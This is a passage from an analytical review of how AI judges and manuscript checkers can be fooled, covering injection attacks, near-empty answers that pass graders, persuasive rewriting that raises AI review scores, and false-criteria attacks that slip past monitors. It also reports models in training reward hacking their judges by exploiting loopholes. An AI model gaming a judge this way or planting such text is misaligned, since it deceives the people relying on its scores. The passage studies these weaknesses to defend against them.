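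| Perplexity filter, passage by passage | 21.7% | 60% rejected |
| Second model as detector | 27.3% | 33% rejected |
| Perplexity filter, whole text | 27.7% | 57% rejected |
| Structured separation of instructions and data | 59.8% (66.3% without it) | 84% of normal scoring preserved |
| Delimiters around the answer | 61.1% | 93% preserved |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.8% | 93% preserved |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8% | 92% preserved |

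The detector has the best balance, but it raises a false alarm on one clean answer in three. A journal could accept that rate if an alarm only sent the manuscript to an editor, but not if it led to rejection. The rates also varied widely among the six translation directions. Li, Xu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, against which the defences would probably do worse.

The wording of the judge's prompt strongly affected the results, but no wording was best for every model. Under one attack, Mistral 7B failed to choose the reference in 37.5% of cases with a bare prompt and in 96.3% with a more detailed prompt from a benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B failed in 6.7% of cases with the bare prompt, 0% with the detailed one, and 73.3% with a third prompt from Google.

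The team then improved the detailed prompt automatically, changing one component at a time and keeping what worked best. With the new prompt, Mistral 7B's average failure rate over three attacks fell from 61.7% to 17.5%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 15.4% to 3.6%. OpenChat 3.5's rose from 2.1% to 6.1%, even though the team had tuned the prompt on that model, using a single language pair. The paper nonetheless describes the new prompt as consistently better than the existing ones.

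### Commands, misleading context and committees

Maloyan's October 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compares attacks that tell the judge what verdict to give with attacks that change the context of the evaluation. It also tests an evolutionary search, which mutates and recombines promising attack texts and queries the judge 1,000 times for each attack. An attack succeeded if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the outcome of a comparison. Each figure in the table below comes from 200 prompts across four tasks and has a margin of error of six to seven percentage points.

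| Judge | Plain command | Misleading context | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

Misleading context did better than the plain command by about nine points on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and by ten on the larger Gemma, but worse by twelve on Llama. A second context attack, which overloaded the judge with difficult vocabulary, did worse than the plain command on every model. Both context attacks also contained a command, so the experiment can't show whether context would work without one. That is a question for the experiments on persuasion without instructions.

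The search used 1,000 queries but had at most a modest advantage over the best hand-written attack. On GPT-4, it beat the plain command by 13.3 points, a lead Maloyan stresses, but it beat misleading context, which needs no search, by only 4.5. On the other models, it ranged from 6.4 points ahead of the best hand-written attack to 1.9 points behind. Together with the RobustJudge results, this suggests that for judges of this generation, a well-written injection is nearly as dangerous as one found by search. Searching may help more against models that resist plain instructions, such as those in the Wharton grading experiments, but neither Maloyan nor RobustJudge tested any such models.

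The most effective defence in Maloyan's thesis was a committee of several models that judge the same text and decide by majority vote. The search succeeded 39.4% of the time against three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. Maloyan measures the improvement from 73.8%, the rate for the weakest single judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, at 42.9%, a committee of three only slightly lowers the success rate, while a committee of seven halves it but needs about seven times the computation.

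Simple probability shows when voting helps. If an attack fools each of three judges independently with probability *p*, it fools the majority with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If the attack fooled each judge independently 73.8% of the time, its rate against the smaller Gemma, it would fool a majority of three judges 83% of the time, so the committee would be worse than one judge alone. At 42.9%, its rate against Claude 3 Opus, it would fool a majority of three judges 39% of the time and a majority of seven 35% of the time. The actual committee of seven did much better than that, so the attack must have fooled its members less often than it fooled Claude 3 Opus alone.

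Maloyan's explanation is that an attack tailored to one model works only partly on others. Between open models, 50.5% to 62.6% of attacks transferred, and committees from a single model family brought much smaller gains. But a committee of seven must include models beyond the five in the table, which may simply have been harder to fool. The protection would probably weaken if the attacker could run the search against the whole committee. Even then, disagreement among members would still help, because Maloyan's procedure sends texts with low agreement to a person.

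### Near-empty answers accepted as correct

Training a model against a checker can produce attack texts by accident. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a model to solve problems, using Qwen2.5-72B as a judge to reward answers that matched a reference solution. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only the stock opening of a solution, which the judge marked as correct.

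The team then tested ten near-empty answers, some only a punctuation mark, on five sets of reasoning and mathematics questions. None contained a solution, so every pass was a false pass. The table includes each judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
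|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers but passed two thirds of the near-empty ones. A validation study that uses only ordinary documents would miss this kind of weakness because it would not include the texts that reveal it.

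Retraining was the most reliable repair. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences of solutions, all labelled incorrect, to 160,000 graded answers. A judge trained on this data rejected nearly all of the near-empty answers, none of which the data included, and its verdicts on ordinary answers still matched people's.

Other repairs were less dependable. Having the judge reason before its verdict and vote over five attempts lowered the average false-pass rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge had only the answer and the reference, worked very well in mathematics, lowering Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to assess the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

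### Which loophole a model in training will find

A judge may have a dozen such weaknesses, and a model in training will usually exploit one or two of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a November study, predict which one comes first. A loophole can earn a reward only if the model happens to produce the pattern and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the pattern's exposure:

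exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × false-pass rate for the pattern

If training samples 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes the checker 60% of the time will pass about 6 times per step on average. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time will pass about 0.7 times per step. Training is more likely to discover the first pattern, even though the second is more likely to fool the checker when it appears.

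Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small model learning mathematics. The model rarely produced the 14 patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers planted the patterns in its earlier training in varying amounts. In 36 subsequent training runs with seven judges, the model exploited a loophole in 12. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12 of those runs, while the one with the highest false-pass rate came first in only six.

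The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the model rarely solves a problem, a near-empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only high-scoring one in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

The judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. Blocking a known loophole by rule also did little to prevent exploitation. In two of four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, but the model exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited before. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that had emerged first, and another replaced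 it 10 or 20 steps later in a run of 300.

Some judges rarely accepted any of the attack patterns. xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no training run exploited it. Of two general models from 2026, Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, whereas Qwen3.6-35B accepted one pattern on 84.7% and hardly any of the others. A test that left out that pattern would have given Qwen3.6-35B an almost perfect result.

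### From short answers to whole documents

The false-pass rates for near-empty answers do not apply to manuscripts, because an editor would notice an empty submission and a journal has no reference solution to compare it with. But the tendency to reward signs of good work in place of the work itself may carry over. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. A search uses only the total score, so it will exploit the biases whenever that is easier than improving the quality.

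Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in open-ended answers to medical and scientific questions, which are closer to documents. A checker marked each answer against a list of criteria, and its marks were the reward. At regular intervals, the team asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met were in fact met. With GPT-4o mini as the checker, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

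In 36% of the wrongly credited criteria, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the checker credited something that the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a passage on the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weaker checker made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Manuscripts offer many opportunities for such errors. For example, a checker may pass a paper that only reports its sample size when the criterion also requires a justification.

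Training with a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Judges given the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete according to the criteria, but less accurate and less concise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces this kind of exploitation by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, and omitting 30% to 50% worked best. In training experiments reported in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), an agent learned to pass a judge with messages full of code-like clutter and no useful content. A separate style check stopped this.

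Few authors will train a model against a journal's checker, but an author who revises a draft and keeps whichever version a public model scores higher is running a small search of the same kind, perhaps without intending to cheat. None of these experiments measured how much such revision raises a manuscript's score without improving the manuscript. A developer can at least test for this weakness by giving the checker documents that have the expected headings and stock phrases but lack the content the criteria require.

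## Experiments where the document persuades without giving instructions

Experiments published in 2026 show that text written to make a good impression can also influence a checker's verdict, even when the document contains no instructions to the checker. A journal that removed every hidden instruction from its submissions would still receive such text.

### Revising a paper until it scores higher

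An author who revises a paper in response to an AI reviewer, and keeps only the drafts it rates more favourably, can gain about one point on a ten-point scale. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, measured this on more than 500 unpublished machine-learning papers. A language model read three AI reviews of a paper, rewrote parts of it in response, and sent the new version for three more reviews. It kept the new version only if the reviews became more favourable, and it repeated this up to eight times. The model could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and could rephrase the methods and analysis without changing the facts. It could not change tables, figures, equations, proofs or numbers.

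Scores rose from 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, from 4.18 to 5.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5 mini. The average gain across the three reviewers was 1.21 points. The study also reports a success rate of 75.1%, but it counts any gain of at least one point as a success, whether or not the verdict changed. Acceptance starts at 6 on the ICLR scale, so a paper that rose from 3 to 5 counted as a success even though it would still be rejected. Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as a single dataset, mostly stopped rising between 5.0 and 5.5.

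The procedure keeps the best of several versions, so some of the gain could be luck. But scores varied little between repeated reviews of the same version, with a standard deviation of 0.28 for Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the best of eight equally good versions, each judged by the average of three such reviews, would add only about 0.2 points for Sonnet 4 and 0.1 for Sonnet 4.5.

On a subset of the papers, the team compared this search with three simpler methods.

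| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper after one round of reviews | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper with a fixed set of techniques | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Full search guided by the reviews | +1.53 | +1.02 |

Repeated revision with fixed techniques produced more than half of the full search's gain, even though it was not meant to be adversarial. An author who only wants to improve a draft could therefore benefit from the same weakness.

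Papers revised for one model also gained an average of 0.88 points when a different model reviewed them, compared with 1.42 points from the original model on the same papers. The smallest gain for any pair of models was 0.13. An author can therefore raise a paper's score without knowing which model a journal uses, although revising for the wrong one helps less.

Attracting praise was easier than removing criticism. The reviews became more positive about the paper's strengths in 86% of rounds, but their criticism of its weaknesses softened in only 68% and became harsher in the other 32%. In about one in six of the rounds that raised the score, the criticism became harsher but the praise outweighed it.

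### Which kinds of wording matter

Each round of that search combined several edits, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one kind of wording. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) changed one feature of the writing at a time. The study took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each paper in full. Each rewrite altered one of six features in one of two directions, for example by stating the paper's novelty more assertively or more cautiously.

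This produced 2,880 rewrites. Another 1,200 changed all six features in the stronger direction at once, some over several passes, for a total of 4,080. Five models reviewed the originals and the rewrites: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model reviewed every version once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one.

The table gives the average change from the original across all reviewers, rewriters and prompts. The last two columns give the gap between the stronger and weaker versions of the same paper.

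| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
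| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

Evidence and novelty had the largest effects, followed by the breadth of the claims. Elaborate prose made almost no difference. The effects of novelty and breadth came mostly from penalties for caution, whereas the presentation of evidence raised and lowered scores by about the same amount.

The average change in score reached +0.93 for stronger framing of evidence and −0.73 for more cautious claims of novelty in individual combinations of rewriter, reviewer and prompt. Both extremes occurred with Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and the strict prompt, so the effect would usually be smaller. The effect on decisions is easier to interpret. The share of reviews that gave a paper 6 or more was 13 percentage points higher when the evidence was framed emphatically than when it was framed with restraint. The difference was 12 points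 for novelty and 9 for breadth.

None of the reviewers could search the web, so they could judge novelty only from their training and the paper's own account of earlier work. This may be why assertiveness about novelty mattered so much.

Most reviewers also seem to have treated stronger wording as better science. They scored soundness, presentation and contribution separately, and changes in the overall score generally followed soundness and contribution much more closely than presentation. The correlation with the overall change reached 0.80 for contribution in one combination, but never exceeded 0.30 for presentation.

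### Rewrites that lost marks in both directions

With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rewrites a lower average score than the originals in 23 of the 24 combinations of rewriter, feature and direction, including 11 of the 12 in which the wording became stronger. It still scored the stronger versions higher than the weaker ones, but it usually scored the original higher than both.

Each reviewer scored each original only once per prompt, so if those scores happened to be unusually high, every rewrite would look worse. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Sonnet 5, because its scores for the rewrites averaged about 0.2 points below its scores for the originals with each prompt, and it scored the originals separately for each one. Still, comparing two rewrites of the same original gives better evidence than comparing a rewrite with the original, because the original's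 score cancels out.

Papers that an AI reviewer first scored between 1 and 3 gained an average of 1.05 points from stronger framing of evidence, while those first scored between 8 and 10 lost 0.19. Chance probably explains much of this pattern, since unusually low first scores tend to rise on a second reading. The pattern disappeared when Li, Wang and colleagues grouped the papers by their human ratings instead, as one would expect if luck in the first AI score had caused most of it. They acknowledge that chance and the limits of the scale may be partly responsible.

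Strengthening all six features at once didn't reliably raise scores either. Opus 4.8's combined rewrites gained 0.29 points with the standard prompt and 0.46 with the strict one, but GPT-5.5's gained less than 0.05 with either prompt. A second pass added a little more for Opus, and a third added almost nothing.

A second rewrite guided by a review did no better than one without a review. This seems to conflict with the search by Yang and colleagues, which depended on reviews. But their search got its reviews from the model that would give the final score, and it discarded versions that did worse. In the rhetoric study, the rewriting model reviewed its own draft, and every result counted. Selecting the better drafts may therefore matter more than having a review.

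### What the strict prompt changed

The strict prompt required reviewers to start from rejection, raise the rating only for concrete evidence, and not reward polished writing or confident framing without technical support. Under this prompt, the average score of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower, but the ranking of the papers changed little.

The strict prompt's harsher scores were also closer to human ones. With the standard prompt, all five reviewers rated the original papers 0.4 to 2.9 points above the human average. With the strict prompt, four of the five came within about half a point of that average.

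But the reviewers did not become less sensitive to wording. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity did not change consistently, noting that the average effect of a rewrite was close to zero with both prompts. That average is a poor measure of sensitivity because the gains from stronger wording cancel the losses from weaker wording. The gaps in the table are a better measure, and for evidence and novelty they were wider with the strict prompt.

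Whether the strict prompt increased or reduced the effect of framing depended on the reviewer. Opus 4.8's stronger framing of evidence raised Gemini's average score by 0.23 with the standard prompt and by 0.93 with the strict one. Gemini's scores for the originals already averaged 7.7 with the standard prompt, which probably left less room for an increase. For Qwen, the average gap between stronger and weaker versions narrowed under the strict prompt, whichever model did the rewriting. Telling a checker to ignore confident framing therefore doesn't guarantee that it will.

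### Whether the science stayed the same

Both teams' claim that they kept the scientific content fixed is only partly true. Yang and colleagues had three people compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without telling them which was which. The raters scored each pair on five aspects, giving 2 if the versions matched, 1 if they differed partly or the difference was unclear, and 0 if they differed materially.

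| Aspect | Average rating out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results and evidence | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

By the team's own threshold, 20 of the 30 pairs preserved the content, yet the paper concludes that the scientific content was unchanged. The ratings support this for the methods and the setup, but the main claims averaged 0.97, which means they usually changed at least in part.

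The rhetoric study constrained the rewriter with instructions and with automated checks of citations, labels, equations, code and similar elements. Within those limits, the rewriter could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and Li, Wang and colleagues did not require each sentence to keep its exact meaning. Some of the six features can hardly be changed without changing the paper's claims. Broadening the scope, for example, means claiming that the work applies more widely.

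If a paper's claims grow while its evidence stays the same, a careful reviewer should lower the score for overclaiming, so a higher score is still an error. But one technique in Yang and colleagues' search was to scale back exaggerated claims, which deserves a better score. Their ratings don't show whether the claims grew or shrank. The two studies therefore support a narrower conclusion than their authors draw, that AI reviewers respond to what a paper says about its experiments even when the experiments stay the same. Neither study had people review the rewritten papers, so it is also unclear whether human reviewers' scores would change less.

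### Explanations that stand in for repairs

A revision can respond to a criticism without fixing the fault. Yang and colleagues describe in detail one paper whose score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 3 to 6. The paper proposed a way to measure how well methods for simplifying complex data preserve the data's structure, and tested it with five methods on two datasets.

The first review criticized the paper for not comparing its measure with similar ones. The rewriting model added a paragraph explaining why such a comparison was impractical. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper's authors had never decided against the comparison and had simply not done it. The next review still mentioned the omission, but more mildly and only after acknowledging the explanation.

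The first review had also objected that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The revision described them as "complementary data regimes". The next review repeated that phrase in listing the datasets as a strength, and it objected less strongly to their number. The revision also added some minor limitations to the discussion section. These were the only new weaknesses in the next review, which dropped three of the original six.

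Some of the changes went beyond repackaging. The reviewer had complained that the paper had no analysis of computational cost, and the revision added one. If that analysis was sound, the reviewer was right to drop the complaint. The revision also added a formal proposition with a proof, which restated a known relationship. This addition seems to conflict with the rule that proofs were off limits. The case shows how a reviewer can mistake an explanation for a repair, but a single paper chosen as an illustration can't show how often that happens.

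Document checkers are especially vulnerable to persuasion when a criterion requires only that the author explain something. Any plausible sentence could satisfy the question "Does the paper justify its sample size?", including one written after the experiment to meet the checklist. The manuscript alone rarely shows whether the reason is genuine. A checker can at least test whether the reason is consistent with the rest of the paper, and an editor can ask for a protocol or a calculation that predates the results.

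### Documents that supply their own criteria

A document can also misstate the rules the checker should use to judge it. In *Reasoning Hijacking* (January 2026), Liu, Tang and Tung added false classification rules to emails, online comments and film reviews. A false rule might be that only emails with active links count as spam. The added text then applied the rule to the document and reached the wrong label, but it included no instruction to abandon the task or give a particular answer.

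Liu and colleagues counted how many initially correct verdicts the attack reversed. With Gemma 3 27B, it reversed 94% of verdicts on toxic comments, 94% on negative film reviews and 96% on spam. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90%, 78% and 93%. Adding warnings and reminders to the prompt left Gemma's rates at 94% or higher. By contrast, one of those defences cut the success rate of a command-based attack on film reviews from 100% to 1.6%.

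Gemma still appeared to be doing its job under the false-rule attack. The researchers tested this by giving it four additional instructions, such as to return its answer in a particular format. It followed three of them 98% of the time and the fourth, an extra task, 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the fourth when there was no attack. Under attacks that issued commands, it followed none of the four additional instructions more than half the time. A monitor that checks whether the model has abandoned its task would therefore detect many command attacks but few false rules.

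The full attack supplies criteria and also states a conclusion, as the planted recommendation did in the urology experiment. A stripped-down version, which gave the false rules without the worked argument, still reversed between 46% and 58% of Gemma's verdicts. This result is better evidence about the effect of false criteria alone. It also helps answer a question that Maloyan's thesis left open, because it shows that misleading context can work without a command.

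Liu and colleagues stress that defences against commands miss this attack, but one such defence, SecAlign, helped considerably. It trains a model to prefer its legitimate instructions over injected ones. With SecAlign, the attack succeeded 15% of the time on comments and 23% on film reviews, though still 55% on spam.

The experiments used five open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and all the texts were short. A checker reading a twelve-page manuscript has much more genuine evidence to weigh against a false rule, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be harder to mislead. However, the attack tended to work better where a model was more accurate on clean texts (the correlation across models and tasks was 0.62), so, as with near-empty answers, accuracy on ordinary texts does not guarantee resistance.

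### Where clear writing ends

Authors are supposed to present their work well. A numbered list of contributions helps a reader, and so does an honest explanation of why an experiment was impossible. Yang and colleagues argue that such clarification can't be cleanly separated from manipulation, because the same edit can be either. A rewritten related-work section may compare a paper fairly with earlier work or exaggerate its novelty, depending on whether the description matches what the research did.

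Suppose two papers contain the sentence "This is the first method that works with missing data," and it is true in one and false in the other. A filter that looks for commands finds none in either paper, and no filter could separate the two claims by their wording, since it is identical. To tell them apart, software would have to compare the claim with earlier research, which is the reviewer's job.

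False criteria should be easier to catch, because an author seldom needs to tell a journal how to apply its own rules. Software could flag such passages for an editor, though some honest statements look similar, such as a note that twelve participants is a normal sample in a specialised field. Liu and colleagues also found that models' attention to their original instructions fell measurably under attack. An organisation that runs its own model could monitor this, but one that rents a model usually can't see the internal data this requires.

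In the rhetoric study, making claims of novelty more cautious lowered a paper's score by 0.35 points on average, although good scientific practice often requires caution. Honest authors who write this way lose points, and filtering documents cannot restore them. The problem is therefore partly one of fairness, and it would remain even if every author were honest.

Yang and colleagues recommend that a reviewer score the methods, experiments and results first, and judge the writing separately. This is sensible, but they did not test it, and the strict prompt's results are a reason to be cautious about relying on instructions alone. They also recommend testing a checker with presentation-only edits before using it. A journal could do this with its own past submissions by having a model write an assertive and a cautious version of each of a few dozen papers, having people confirm that the claims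 and results still match, and comparing the checker's verdicts over several runs.

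## Studies of cases with more than one defensible verdict

A journal needs human ratings to find out whether a checker's verdicts are right, and not only whether wording sways them. But careful people disagree about how to rate some documents.

### Why careful raters disagree

Suppose a criterion requires a study's sample to be large enough to support its conclusions, and two raters disagree about a trial with 40 patients. The criterion may be vague, since it sets no minimum. The manuscript may lack a fact that would settle the matter, such as how many patients dropped out. The raters may differ on principle, if one would publish a small trial of a rare disease because nothing better is feasible and the other thinks weak evidence does harm even then. One of them may also have misread 40 as 400.

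An editor can rewrite a vague criterion, ask the author for a missing fact, and have a careless rater look again. These steps will not resolve a difference of principle, which someone has to decide or leave open.

Researchers use conflicting names for the first two causes. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, calls a task ambiguous when it gives too little context, and vague when a concept in it, such as "stereotype", lacks a clear definition. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call a term ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, and vague when one meaning has unclear boundaries. By their definitions, "harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and vague because each of these shades gradually into harmlessness. Defining the term in the criteria removes the ambiguity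 but often leaves the vagueness.

There is good evidence that much disagreement is not error. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reviews two relevant studies. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another and found that, for many pairs, disagreement persisted even with more judgements and more context. Chen and Zhang (2023) measured each person's uncertainty separately from the differences between people. Adding context reduced the uncertainty, and discussion reduced the differences, but treating every item the same way tended to improve one and worsen the other.

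Language models add errors of their own, some of which appear as verdicts that change from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found this variation in model judges' scores. But a changed verdict is not always a mistake, since a nearly even split between runs may mean the case could go either way. Differences between models, such as those among the chat services that Tomazini and colleagues tested, are just as hard to interpret, because the models may have made different mistakes or applied different standards.

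### Forced choice and response sets

Most human ratings used to validate checkers are forced choices, where the rater must pick exactly one option. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show how this format can distort validation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their paper on gold labels. A rater who finds both Yes and No reasonable has to choose one, and the recorded answer is then the same as that of a rater who firmly rejects the other option.

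The alternative is to ask raters for their response set, which is every option they find reasonable. A Yes-or-No question has three possible response sets: only Yes, only No, and both. Guerdan and colleagues call a task underspecified when it has more response sets than options. Adding a Maybe option, which raters are told to choose whenever both answers are reasonable, makes the task fully specified because each response set then has its own option.

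In a draft from August 2025, Guerdan and colleagues set out a model of how opinions turn into a tally. Each rater has a stable response set, the options that person would endorse on every careful reading, and *θ* gives the share of raters with each set. Raters sometimes overlook an option or endorse one by mistake, and a table of probabilities, *E*, describes how often one response set turns into another in this way. A second table, *F*, gives the probability of picking each option from each response set when the format allows only one. The observed shares of Yes and No are then

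*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

Here *θ* is the only part that represents what the raters think, and *O* is the only part that a forced-choice survey records.

Suppose 100 raters judge whether a manuscript justifies its sample size, and none makes a mistake. Some accept both Yes and No as answers, and a fifth of those raters pick Yes when forced to choose.

| Answers the rater accepts | Raters | Pick Yes | Pick No |
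|---|---|---|---|
| Only Yes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Only No | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Of the 100 raters, 30 accept only Yes, 20 accept only No, and 50 accept either. No wins the vote 60 to 40, although more raters accept Yes (80) than No (70).

The result depends on how the 50 people who accept both answers choose between them. If four fifths of them picked Yes, the tally would be 70 Yes to 30 No, reversing the majority even though nobody's opinion of the manuscript had changed. They may lean towards No because they think a wrong pass is worse than a wrong fail, or merely because of how the form is laid out. Carelessness could have a much smaller effect. If five of the 50 overlooked the case for Yes and accepted only No, the tally would be 39 Yes to 61 No.

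If 40 of 100 raters choose Yes and 60 choose No, the tally alone doesn't show which answers each rater would accept. Perhaps 40 accept only Yes and 60 only No, or perhaps all 100 accept both. The number who accept Yes could therefore be anything from 40 to 100. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no errors, forced choices reveal the set of answers each rater accepts only if the task is fully specified.

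### Validating a checker against the majority

The usual procedure makes No the gold label because 60 of the 100 raters voted for it. It then marks a checker that answers Yes as wrong and one that answers No as right, even though 80 raters would accept Yes and only 70 would accept No.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets instead. For each option, they take the difference between the share of raters who accept it and the probability that the checker accepts it, then add up the squared differences. A smaller total is better. The table applies this to four imaginary checkers and the same 100 raters.

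| Answers the checker accepts | Verdict when forced | Matches the majority label | Squared distance from the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No | Yes | 0.13 |
| Both | Yes | No | 0.13 |
| Only Yes | Yes | No | 0.53 |
| Only No | No | Yes | 0.73 |

The first two checkers accept the same answers, but only one matches the label. The last checker also matches the label, though its judgments differ most from the raters'. Over a large set of documents, this procedure favours checkers that settle doubtful cases the same way the raters do, whether or not they agree with the raters about which answers are reasonable.

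Keeping the full 40% to 60% split, instead of only the majority, preserves more information but still doesn't show whether a checker's response sets match the raters'. A checker that answered Yes on 40% of its runs would match the split perfectly even if its response sets were very different from theirs.

A journal also needs a rule for turning ratings into decisions, and a simple majority of acceptances can't settle this case. The manuscript passes if the journal passes any manuscript for which at least half the raters accept a Yes, but it fails if the journal fails any for which at least half accept a No. Guerdan and colleagues call the choice of threshold a policy decision, and choosing which answer to apply it to is also a policy decision.

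### How much the wrong method costs

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard validation could select judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets.

The more detailed August draft used eight models. The tasks covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, and each judge rated every item ten times in each format. The team then measured how well the selected judges decided which texts to block and estimated how many texts have a given property.

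Judges resolved doubt very differently. When a judge had said under forced choice that a summary was not fluent, the probability that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model. Among the 100 raters in the example, 40 of the 60 who picked No also accept Yes, or 67%, which is higher than for any judge on that task.

On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one measure of agreement with people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of bias to the estimate. The usual method of choosing the judge that agrees best with people did work on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where that judge also gave the best estimate.

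The evidence about human raters is the weakest. The datasets in the draft contained only forced choices, so the team did not know how many raters would have accepted both answers and instead tried a range of assumptions based on how the judges behaved. The experiments therefore show how much damage forced choice can do if people resolve doubt in particular ways, but the damage with real raters could be smaller. The models are also old by late 2026 standards, though the argument about forced choice doesn't depend on how capable the judge is.

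A journal could collect the missing evidence with fairly little effort. In the draft's simulations, both kinds of rating for only 100 items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Where only forced choices exist, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the full split of human ratings with the judge's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence should be measured from the human distribution to the judge's, because the reverse did worse.

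The method works only for a fixed list of options, so it doesn't cover a score from 1 to 100. It also assumes that everyone who accepts both answers on an item has the same probability of picking Yes. That is doubtful for peer reviewers, some of whom are much stricter than others.

### Measuring ambiguity in written criteria

It is better to identify criteria that cause disagreement before anyone applies them. In an October 2026 paper, Dong and colleagues propose a measure called DELTA for doing this with laws, rules and other policies. They define a policy's ambiguity as the amount of disagreement about how it applies to concrete cases.

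Each rater answers two questions about each case: whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the rater's judgement is

*x* = (permits + 1 − prohibits) / 2

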